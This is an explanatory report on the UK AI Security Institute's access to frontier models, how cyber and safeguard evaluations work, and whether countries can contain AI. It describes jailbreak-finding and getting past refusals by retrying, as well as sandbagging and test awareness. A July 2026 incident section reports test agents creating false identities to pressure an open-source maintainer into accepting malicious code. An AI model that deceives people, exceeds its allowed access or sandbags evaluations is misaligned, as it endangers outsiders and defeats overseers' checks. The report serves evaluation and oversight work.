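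The official also described the American review as existing policy "with every new frontier model". That could be true even though AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra, Mythos and Fable before release, if US agencies had tested each of them first. In that case, the request changed the order of testing, and Mythos 5.1 was waiting in a queue. Or Washington may have tightened its policy, and the official chose to describe the new policy as an existing one. The public evidence doesn't show which explanation is correct.

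The British government avoided a public quarrel, saying in a statement that AISI continued to work closely with the US government and with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, and that no country could tackle these risks alone. Officials played down the effect of the request. The timing was awkward for Andy Burnham, who had spent that week at the United Nations arguing for AISI to take a leading part in AI safety worldwide. President Trump had dismissed global AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard.

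On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about it, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Narayan announced in a speech in London that Britain had worked with the US government to retain early access. He gave some of the credit to a recent summit with King Charles III, where ministers and technology executives had talked. He also confirmed that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. According to the Telegraph, Narayan had lobbied for the reversal himself.

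Gemini 4 Argon is weak evidence of a reversal because Google makes it, and the request Politico had reported was to OpenAI and Anthropic. Narayan did not list the other models, so it was unclear whether Mythos 5.1 was among them. The results AISI published for GPT-6.2 Astra in December are better evidence, because they showed that AISI was still receiving OpenAI models without their safeguards. Ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access to anything other than Mythos 5.1.

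Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between Politico's report and the Telegraph's. It may have lasted longer, because the White House must have made its request before a journalist heard of it. Twenty-three days before Politico's story, Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1 without AISI.

Bloomberg asked Narayan how long the new arrangement would last. He said that "when you're reliant on someone else's technology, you have to be clear-eyed" about whether any outcome would be permanent, but he was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models.

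### What the findings have changed

The best-documented effect of testing is that developers fix faults. In March 2026 Narayan told Parliament that AISI had identified a large number of vulnerabilities, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had addressed before release, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The claim comes from the government that funds AISI, and the number of vulnerabilities gives little indication of their severity. It is still easy to believe, because a developer would rather hear about a weakness privately from an institute than from a newspaper after launch, and repairing a filter usually costs less than delaying a release.

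There is much less evidence that an institute's findings have delayed or narrowed a release. Anthropic restricted Mythos 5.1 to approved partners, but AISI had not tested it. The clearest case of a finding taking a product off the market is the American order of June 2026. According to the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from Senator Gillibrand's office, the Commerce Department cited an undisclosed national security concern, which was later described as only a narrow jailbreak finding. The finding had this effect because a department with legal power acted on it. The senators who signed the letter objected that the government and Anthropic then negotiated for 18 days out of public view.

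Some harmful releases went ahead even though an institute was testing models. The Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told the Commons that AISI's pre-release analysis "did not prevent Grok's production of over 3 million sexualised images", according to Westminster Brief. (Grok is xAI's model.) Shortly before, a minister had told another MP that British law already regulates AI systems at the point of use, and that the Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets the government bring more chatbots under the rules on illegal content. Dodds's example shows that a pre-release analysis offers little protection if nobody is obliged to act on it. It doesn't prove that AISI's tests were poor, because testers who look for help with weapons or hacking may never examine image generation.

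Testing before release can also come too late. America First Policy Institute's *Expert Insights* points out that companies use their newest models internally for months before outsiders hear of them, and a government that reviews only releases will miss those months. The New York Times found that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department during testing between May and August 2026. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) similarly warns that risks now emerge earlier, while developers are still building their systems.

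AISI's published warnings have had more visible effects, mostly on people who defend computer networks. When AISI announced in December that two OpenAI models had broken into its best-protected simulated network, the National Cyber Security Centre told British organisations to revisit their risk assessments. Help Net Security reports that the centre's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, added that the test did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. According to PoliticsHome, after Anthropic announced the original Mythos, the government urged businesses in an open letter to plan and rehearse their response to a serious incident.

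An institute's warnings can also prompt ministers to act. Burnham asked AISI to publish its letter to him of 29 November, which is now on the institute's website (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). At the same time, he announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and asked the AI companies to be transparent and to work with AISI on new standards, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind that weekend, so AISI was not his only source.

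### The White House Accord and incident reports

On 29 September, five days after Politico's report, leading American AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal evaluations, independent audits and board oversight, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The commitments are voluntary, though Trump called them "morally binding". A company that breaks them faces embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger.

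The Accord has nevertheless had some effect on access. OpenAI cited it when announcing agreements with four private evaluators. Apollo Research will examine whether selected models, some unreleased, could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, will run two assessments of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training and report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish its discoveries.

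This arrangement addresses part of the problem with testing just before release, since the evaluators can follow a model while OpenAI is still training it. But the company chose its own evaluators and agreed with each on what to examine. Private evaluators also lack a government institute's access to state secrets, so an audit under the Accord could supplement AISI's or CAISI's work but not replace it.

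The American government has moved closer to requiring AI developers to report security incidents. On 4 October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and on 9 October it said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. That announcement seems to have been premature. On 17 October the task force was still considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026), and Clayton described a reporting process that it had yet to establish. Its recommendations are due on 1 February 2027, 120 days after its creation. Until then, the 9 October demand looks more like political pressure than a legal duty.

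The EU already has such a duty under Article 55 of the AI Act, which requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. These reports arrive after something has gone wrong, but they can cover accidents inside a company that a test before release would miss.

### Whether access should be a legal right

Supporters of voluntary access argue that it is faster and more candid. An institute and a company that trust each other can start testing as soon as a model is ready, without a formal demand or a deadline. Engineers can describe a weakness they have not yet fixed, or hand over a version without safeguards, because the institute cannot fine their employer. A company that faces a penalty will probably answer through its lawyers and supply only what the law requires. AISI seems to value this position, writing in October that it was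 "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers and wanted to contribute to an industry-wide effort on standards.

AISI's record partly supports the argument. No British law required OpenAI to submit GPT-6 Astra before release, or to switch off its safeguards for the testers. But goodwill alone may not explain this cooperation. Companies may cooperate partly because they expect a law if they refuse, and ministers have kept that possibility open. Narayan (2026) wrote to the chair of the Commons business committee on 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

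Companies' candour towards AISI also does little for anyone outside it. The government's refusal to say which models AISI has tested may help preserve the companies' trust, but it prevents Parliament from checking how complete the coverage is. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, the business committee's chair, Byrne (2026), complained to de Zoete that the committee had asked to see AISI in July, heard nothing definite until September, and then received a date in a parliamentary recess. According to UK Parliament's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), AISI did give evidence in October, after former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic and current representatives of four large developers had done so. The committee will now compare the companies' safety testing and incident reporting with the protections proposed in the government's cyber security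 bill.

The main argument for a legal right of access is that it would be more reliable than voluntary access. A voluntary arrangement is most likely to fail when a company has a strong reason to refuse, and those may be the cases that matter most. It can also put cooperative companies at a disadvantage, since a developer that waits for AISI's results may lose time to a competitor that doesn't. A law would require the same of every developer. Voluntary access can also be slow. More than three weeks after Mythos 5.1 went to American organisations, AISI still did not have it.

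Yet a British law might not have secured access to Mythos 5.1 either. The simplest access law would apply to models that companies want to offer in Britain, and Anthropic was not offering this one there. Parliament could write a broader law that covered every model made by a company with British customers, wherever it sold the model. Anthropic might then have faced a legal demand from Britain and a contrary request from the US government, which had shown three months earlier how quickly it could shut down a product. A right of access helps an institute much more when a company is reluctant than when the company's own government objects.

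The law would do more good with products that developers do intend to sell in Britain, which include most of the models that ordinary people use. Parliament could require access to such a model before it goes on sale, including access to a version without safeguards, and leave internal documents and conversations with engineers to voluntary agreements. The hard part would be keeping companies candid. If AISI passed its evidence to a regulator that could block a release, as a Commons committee has proposed, companies would have a reason to tell AISI less. Parliament could bar the regulator from penalising a company for what it had volunteered to AISI, but the regulator might then know of a serious danger and be unable to act on it. That bar would need an exception for serious danger, and companies might still withhold information because of it.

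In Washington, much of the argument is about what the government may do once it has a model. The senators who wrote in August wanted clearer standards and a more open process. Anthropic has sent Congress its own draft bill. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, says the bill would replace significant parts of state law with federal rules and set a very high bar for the executive branch to block a model. Calvin also grants that the bill has good provisions. A statute could therefore restrain the American government as well as the developers, and after the June order, companies may want one partly for that reason.

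Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose making AISI less dependent on early access to models. They suggest that it help set requirements that the national accreditation service could use to certify British testing firms, and that it study how to verify what AI developers and AI agents have done. This would give AISI useful work during another interruption in access. It would not solve the access problem, because a certified British firm would still have to ask OpenAI or Anthropic for the model.

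## How a model is tested, and what the tests have found

An institute's testers must turn a broad worry, such as whether a model could help a criminal break into a hospital's computers, into a task they can score. As models improved, AISI moved from questioning them in a chat window in 2023 to short hacking exercises and later to simulated attacks on whole networks, according to its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. As late as spring 2024, the best models could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks.

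### The main kinds of test

The cheapest test is a list of hundreds of questions, with software to score the model's answers. If a model answers 300 out of 500 questions correctly, testers can be fairly confident that its true success rate on questions of that kind is within about four percentage points of 60%. As *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out, the statistics cover only tasks from the same set. It is much less clear how far a skill carries over to a different setting.

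By December 2025, models were outperforming PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge in biology and chemistry, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a press release from the British technology department (DSIT). Such a score shows that a model can give an expert's answers, but not that a beginner with those answers could carry out the experiment, which also takes practice, equipment and materials.

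To find that out, researchers need trials with human participants. They divide volunteers at random into two groups, set both the same task, and let only one group use the model. The other group usually has the internet, because the researchers want to know what the model adds to a search engine. If 30 out of 100 people succeeded with the model and 10 out of 100 without it, the model would have tripled the success rate for people like these on this task. DSIT reports that models were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that they previously could not have done. For a government worried about biological weapons, this finding matters more than the knowledge scores, although making a weapon takes much more than succeeding at one laboratory task.

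Researchers can study persuasion in much the same way, by asking people their opinions before and after a conversation with a model. AISI and its academic partners did this in a study in *Science* with almost 77,000 people, 19 models and 707 political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Both had a larger effect than using a larger model or tailoring the arguments to the individual. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make the models' claims less accurate. The study measured people's answers after a conversation that researchers had arranged, so it is weaker evidence about how they would vote months later.

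Other tests give the model a job to do on a computer. Software called scaffolding passes the model's commands to the computer and returns the results, so the model can work through many steps by itself. In a capture-the-flag exercise, for example, testers hide a piece of text in a vulnerable system, and the model succeeds if it retrieves the text. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes an AISI suite of 95 narrow cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that models completed apprentice-level tasks just over 10% of the time in early 2024 and 50% of the time by the end of 2025. No model could complete any expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of its attempts at them.

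AISI also uses narrow tasks to calculate a model's time horizon, the measure used for its published doubling times. Testers estimate how long a human expert would need for each task, then find the task length at which the model's success rate falls to 80%. If a model succeeded on 95% of one-hour tasks, 80% of three-hour tasks and 40% of eight-hour tasks, its time horizon would be three hours. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that AISI calls this an inexact predictor, because models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly and easily complete others that people find hard.

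A narrow task tests one skill in isolation, but a real attack can involve dozens of steps across several machines, and getting stuck at one step can block everything after it. AISI therefore also builds simulated networks called cyber ranges, where testers record how many steps the model completes and whether it reaches the final goal. A model that reaches the goal can attack a similar network without human help. The results show much less about well-defended networks. When AISI compared open and closed models, it acknowledged that its ranges then had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm.

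Tests of safeguards measure how hard it is to make a model give help it should refuse. AISI's specialists look for a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules, and record how long they need to find one. DSIT reports that this time rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, an increase of roughly 40 times. Every system AISI tested was still vulnerable to some form of bypass.

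If this team took seven hours to find a jailbreak, the safeguards could withstand the team for at most seven hours. A more skilled or luckier attacker might need less time, so the result is an upper limit on the safeguards' strength. Automation can also reduce the time. In February 2026 AISI published an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Developers can at least check that old attacks no longer work. OpenAI does this by rerunning known jailbreaks on new models, according to its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*.

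Open-weight models need a different kind of safeguard, because users can remove refusals and filters. One option is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. AISI tested this on open-weight models that work with proteins and reported in October 2026 that it was effective and selective. AISI also reported that the safeguard might not survive fine-tuning, in which a user trains the model further on new data.

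### Why a test gives a lower bound

A model that completes a task under fair conditions can do that task. But it may fail a task it can do because the testers gave it poor tools, too little computing time or too few attempts. A capability test therefore gives only a lower bound on what the model can do.

Whether a model completes an attack in testing can depend on how many attempts it gets. Suppose it has a 5% chance of success each time, and the attempts are independent. The chance of ten failures in a row is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so testers who run the model ten times will usually see no success. An attacker's chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the chance of success in one attempt. With 100 attempts at 5%, the chance is 99.4%. Real attempts are not fully independent, since a model may get stuck in the same place every time, and a defender who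 notices the first attempt can block the rest. Even so, ten failures are weak evidence that a model is harmless.

Token limits make a similar difference. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and developers use them to measure its work because each one takes computing time. When AISI calculates time horizons, it limits its narrow tasks to 2.5 million tokens to compare models fairly. On a range called The Last Ones it allowed 100 million, and Mythos Preview was still making progress near the limit. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on a harder range used 73.1 million tokens, according to Help Net Security. The smaller limit would have stopped that run after about 3% of its tokens. In 2026 AISI found that raising the limits changed how difficult a task agents could solve and how fast the most advanced models appeared to be improving.

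A model that fails a test may pass it weeks later. In April 2026, Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, a range that simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI cautioned that the result didn't necessarily reflect the model's skill with industrial equipment, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network. By the middle of May, it had completed Cooling Tower in three out of ten attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). AISI may have used a later version of the model or a different set-up.

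Small differences between models' scores mean little. AISI gave Mythos Preview 73% on expert tasks in April, but Digital Watch reports that the model scored 68.6% in a comparison with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 71.4%. The 4.4-point gap between Mythos Preview's two scores is larger than the 2.8-point gap between the two models.

A test can also overstate what a model can do. If testers accidentally leave a shortcut open, or the answer is available online, a model can get credit for a skill it never used. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. A success is good evidence only after somebody has read the record of the run to check how the model succeeded. These records can be very long, so AISI has released a free tool, Transect, to help evaluators follow an agent's work and decide what to investigate.

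### The Last Ones and Zero Energy

The Last Ones simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all the steps, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, vulnerable networks by itself once given access, but was not sure whether it could attack well-defended ones.

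| Range | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 in April 2026; 6 of 10 in May |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 at first; 3 of 10 in May |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | Not completed in April 2026; 3 of 10 in May |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | No successes |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

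Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. A model that succeeds three times in ten could plausibly have a true rate between about 7% and 65%, so the rise from three successes to six may be partly or entirely luck. The April result was important mainly because no model had finished the range before.

AISI meant Zero Energy to be much harder and built it with help from the American security company SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed its security design. Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate parts for general business, administration and research. Its protections include single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and automated security software on the machines. To succeed, a model has to gain administrative control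 of the research systems.

In The Last Ones, the builders planted a series of weaknesses that led to the goal. They planted no such route in Zero Energy, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The NCSC had reviewed the range without finding a complete route, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy.

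On 1 December 2026 AISI announced that two models had done so. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure problem ended its twelfth early, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes suggest a true success rate of at least about 74% under the same conditions.

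GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Help Net Security's account of AISI's technical report. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI gave the models the objective but no hints. The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior in any of its earlier ranges.

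AISI listed many caveats to these results. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, so the runs don't show what an ordinary customer could do. The network had automated protection but no security team, human or AI, to notice an intrusion and respond. A standard Windows password protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September onwards. The network was small, with no cloud services, no real users and none of the old equipment that most companies accumulate.

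A misconfigured router in the range let the models reach internal systems directly from their starting machine, though without login details. AISI had meant them to break into the outer machines first. The runs therefore show what the models could do once inside the network, but provide little evidence that they could have got there unaided. The error doesn't easily explain the gap between the models, however, because GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed.

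AISI nevertheless said that its findings "should be read as a floor, not a ceiling", The Jakarta Post reports. That is reasonable for this network and starting position, since better scaffolding, a larger budget or a person steering the agent might have improved the results. But the findings do not establish a floor for performance against a company with a good security team, because the missing defenders and the faulty router made the task easier, and AISI did not measure by how much.

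Other evidence suggests that the improvement was not limited to one range. Irregular, a private testing company, used real software as targets. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found and exploited several previously unknown flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol had not identified, some of them in widely used software. The simulated network Zero Energy may also be more secure than many live business networks, according to the NCSC's comments in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Peter Haigh of the NCSC thought it possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

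### What tests can miss

Testers want to know how a model will behave outside the test, and this is harder to predict if the model can tell it is being tested. It might then behave unusually well, or deliberately do badly (known as sandbagging). AISI investigated part of this problem in April 2026 by running OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox (an isolated environment) on its research platform. AISI reports that, despite initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. The experiment shows that disguising a test is difficult, but it doesn't show that the agent behaved differently because of what it had found.

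If a model sandbagged a hacking test, the result would understate its ability but would still be a valid lower bound. Sandbagging is a bigger problem for tests of whether a model would act against its developer's wishes, because a model that recognises the test could behave well only during the test. In December 2025, AISI published a comparison of ten methods for detecting sandbagging. It has also studied how changes in a model's surroundings affect its willingness to act against users' intentions.

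Testers often have very little time. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI launched the model in the middle of the month, according to Diario TI. At the median speed, 12 runs would take about 185 hours one after another, so AISI must have run several copies at once. An existing range can produce results in four days with enough computing power, but a trial in which volunteers learn laboratory work takes longer. The results were not public until 1 December, about two weeks after the launch, although OpenAI may have received them earlier.

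Even a good test may not stay useful for long. In May 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in AISI's narrow suite, despite the limit of 2.5 million tokens. ITPro reports that the longest task would take a human expert only 12 hours. Testers calculate a model's time horizon by finding the task length at which its success rate falls to 80%, which they cannot do if it succeeds at every length. AISI said the calculation would already have been impossible without the token limit.

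Zero Energy had the same problem from the start, because a model solved it the first time AISI used it. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told the Guardian, according to Engadget. The range can still distinguish GPT-5.6 Sol from its successors, but the two Astra models have indistinguishable success rates and differ only in speed and cost, and a more capable model would score no higher than they do.

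In the next version, AISI plans to isolate the parts of the network better, start models both outside and inside the network, and test other companies' models. In April it had promised ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to intrusions. Zero Energy partly met that promise, with automated protection but nobody to act on an alarm. A range with a human security team would show whether models can get past human defenders, which is what most companies care about. But it would be expensive to run, and people cannot defend dozens of copies of a network at once.

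The trend is hard to judge because tests go out of date so quickly. In May AISI said it was unclear whether the latest results were an isolated jump or the start of faster progress. In December it called the rate of progress since April "striking" and said there was no evidence that the acceleration would slow, The Jakarta Post reports. That fairly describes eight months of results, but AISI had changed its hardest test in the meantime, so it cannot express the progress from The Last Ones to Zero Energy as a single rate.

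### The unsanctioned actions of July 2026

In July 2026 AISI's own testing put outsiders at risk. The institute was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one, using seven models in a total of 122 runs. It gave the agents live internet access, partly so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber filters. On the morning of 28 July its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from.

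The team found that an agent had tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It had created several false identities and used them to press the project's human maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two in one of its 35 runs.

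The rate was about 21% for Mythos 5 and about 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol on these figures, but these rates are poor guides to how often either model would do this elsewhere. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent. That agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts, so the runs were not independent.

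AISI found no evidence of harm to anyone outside. In its own published account, OpenAI wrote that one server hosted attack code on the public internet, but that the set-up didn't work. But AISI also wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

AISI accepted part of the blame. In some runs, an error in the instructions wrongly implied that the task could not be solved within the intended limits, and nobody had told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to use the internet only for the intended purpose. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. These mistakes do not fully explain the behaviour, because in some runs an agent had the instructions it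 needed to solve the task properly and still acted this way. AISI also could not tell how far the agent had treated the people it contacted as part of a fictional exercise. None of the agents tried to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's own systems, so this was a failure to limit what they could do with the access they had been given.

Within about an hour of the alert, AISI had stopped all the related evaluations, isolated the machines and disabled internal access to its most capable models. But the behaviour had begun on 25 July and gone unnoticed for about three days. The team relied on general security monitoring and did not monitor the evaluation itself as it ran. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the NCSC, said after this and similar incidents that relying only on detection after the fact "will not be enough". On 29 July another evaluator, Irregular, told OpenAI about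 a similar incident involving OpenAI's models in a different set of hacking tests.

AISI did not say when it lifted the halt, but it had evidently resumed some testing by 28 September, when it published new results for GPT-6 Astra. The separate interruption in British access that autumn came from the American restrictions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

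AISI set out the main security changes to its evaluations in its report on the incident, and on 1 October it published an update on the changes it had made and the work that remained. Testers must now justify giving agents internet access, which had been the default in cyber ranges. AISI was adding detailed controls over which outside systems an agent could reach, and monitoring that could flag or block an action as it happened. It would also check that each task could be solved by the intended route, and plan every evaluation on the assumption that a capable model might go beyond its instructions. It was auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed, and intended to have METR independently review the incident.

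AISI ran Zero Energy under stricter conditions. The models had no internet access, and AISI separately monitored their actions to keep them within the test's limits, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*. AISI has also moved some of its research on this behaviour into simulations, where no real maintainer is at risk. In the results of 28 September, GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks of the kind seen in July more often than earlier OpenAI models.

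These precautions make the results harder to interpret. A real attacker would have the internet, with its tools and documentation, so an offline test may understate what a model could do for that attacker. AISI had given its agents internet access to measure what they could do under the conditions available to a capable human attacker. A model may also detect that it is in a simulation.

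## How AI systems cross borders, and whether one country can contain them

After the incidents of July 2026, AISI cut the agents in its hardest cyber test off from the internet. No government can do that to every agent that a foreign company runs, and it is also hard to keep people from using or downloading a foreign model. A simple argument concludes that one country cannot contain AI at all:

1. AI systems are digital.
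2. People can copy digital goods, or reach them from anywhere, at almost no cost.
3. So no country can keep an AI system, or its effects, inside or outside its territory.
4. So national regulation alone fails.

### Testing the premises

AI systems are digital in the sense that a model's weights are a file and a conversation with a hosted model is an exchange of messages. But the weights do nothing until somebody runs them, which takes chips, electricity and a building. A government may therefore be able to find the building where a model runs even if it cannot find every copy of the weights.

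Copying a large AI model takes far less hardware than running it. A model with a trillion weights, each taking up one byte, is a one-terabyte file, which fits on a portable drive and takes a little over two hours to send at one gigabit per second. To run the model, its owner must hold the weights in the memory of the chips that do the calculations. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, holds 80 gigabytes, so a single copy needs at least 13 of them. Most frontier companies keep their weights private so that others can't copy them.

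Even if copying were free, containment might still be possible, at least in part. Pirated films and computer viruses are also digital, and countries still have laws against them because a law that stops most people is worth having. But containing a model is different from containing its effects. A country could keep a model's weights at home while the model's effects spread abroad, or ban a foreign model and still be attacked by people using it elsewhere.

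That reply is less reassuring when a single success could be a disaster. Suppose 1,000 people want to use a model for a serious attack, and each has an independent 1% chance of succeeding. At least one success is then almost certain. If a restriction stops 95% of them, 50 remain, and the chance of at least one success falls to 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, which is much lower but still dangerous. Even that figure is probably too low, because the people who get round a restriction tend to be the more capable ones.

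Whether national regulation can work alone depends on its purpose and on which country writes it. A country can regulate how its own hospitals and banks use AI even if it cannot keep a model out. After the American order of June 2026, Anthropic took two models offline worldwide, so one country's rule affected users everywhere.

### Six routes across a border

| Route | What crosses the border | Who can stop it, and when | Can anyone undo it? |
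|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Requests and answers | The provider or its home government, at any time; the user's government, partly | Access, yes; answers already given, no |
| Downloaded weights | The model file | The developer or its home government, before publication | No |
| Stolen weights | The model file | The developer, before the theft | No |
| Imitation from outputs | Answers that become training data | The provider, while someone is collecting them | No |
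| Foreign model inside a product | The model file, or requests and answers | The seller or the government of the country of sale, at any time | The sale, yes |
| Agents acting abroad | Commands and data | The company running the agent, or the owner of the target computer | Access, yes; copied data, no |

Hosted access is the easiest of these to control, because the provider has to keep supplying the service. It can see each customer's internet address, and usually a payment card or phone number, and can refuse whole countries. When Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, it excluded even AISI. This looks like a counterexample to the claim that no country can keep an AI system inside its territory, although the public might never learn if an approved organisation had let a foreigner use its account.

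The user's government can take the cruder step of blocking the service. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy until late April. Italians could still reach it through a virtual private network, which makes a connection appear to come from another country. Such a block keeps out most businesses and casual users, but criminals can easily get around it.

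Control over an open-weight model largely ends when the developer publishes it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* points out that no laboratory can enforce a guardrail after the model is downloaded. Refusals trained into the model remain, but AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports tests in which they did little. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and the testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times.

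The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI tested it jointly, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the newest frontier models at cyber tasks. If they had found something alarming, they would have had at most 11 days before the weights were due out, and no authority over Moonshot. They could have warned network defenders, and their governments could have appealed to the company or to Beijing. Once weights are public, a government can tell a hosting site to remove them or forbid its own companies to use them, but neither step deletes the copies on other people's machines.

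Theft can also carry a closed model across borders. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them on a public file-sharing network. Meta could not recover the copies. A thief who took a current frontier model would still need chips to run it and would receive no updates, so the stolen copy would gradually fall behind newer models. But the thief would have the model's full abilities at once, with nobody monitoring how they were used. Only the developer's own security prevents such a theft, so its home government may want to regulate that security.

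A developer can imitate a closed model without having its weights, a method researchers call distillation. The developer sends the model many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to respond the same way. In 2023 a team at Stanford University trained a small Meta model on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. The resulting model, Alpaca, cost less than $600 to make and followed simple instructions much as the OpenAI model did. A provider can limit the number of questions and close accounts that seem to be harvesting answers, but a careful imitator can spread the questions over many accounts that look like those of ordinary customers.

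Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, can pass on only what those answers contain. Kimi K3 trailed leading American models by a wide margin at turning software flaws into working attacks, and The Decoder raised distillation as a possible explanation. This is plausible because closed models refuse many hacking requests, so an imitator learns less about hacking from their answers than about other subjects. If this explanation is right, safeguards on a hosted model also slow down its imitators. But Moonshot may have had less computing power or put less effort into cyber skills, and the test results don't show which explanation is right.

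A foreign model can also enter a country inside a domestic product. A British company might sell software for answering patients' letters that runs GLM-5.2 on a server in Leeds, and the hospital that buys it may never learn who trained the model. The company might choose an open model because it could keep the patients' data on its own server, and the developer could not change or withdraw the model. An open model may also be cheaper. Using advertised prices, AISI put the cost per task at $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro on tasks that both models solved every time.

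National regulation works fairly well on this route. British law applies to both the seller and the hospital, and a regulator can order the product off the market without needing agreement from anyone abroad. But the regulator needs to know which model the product uses, so a duty to disclose it would help.

### The Medicare portal

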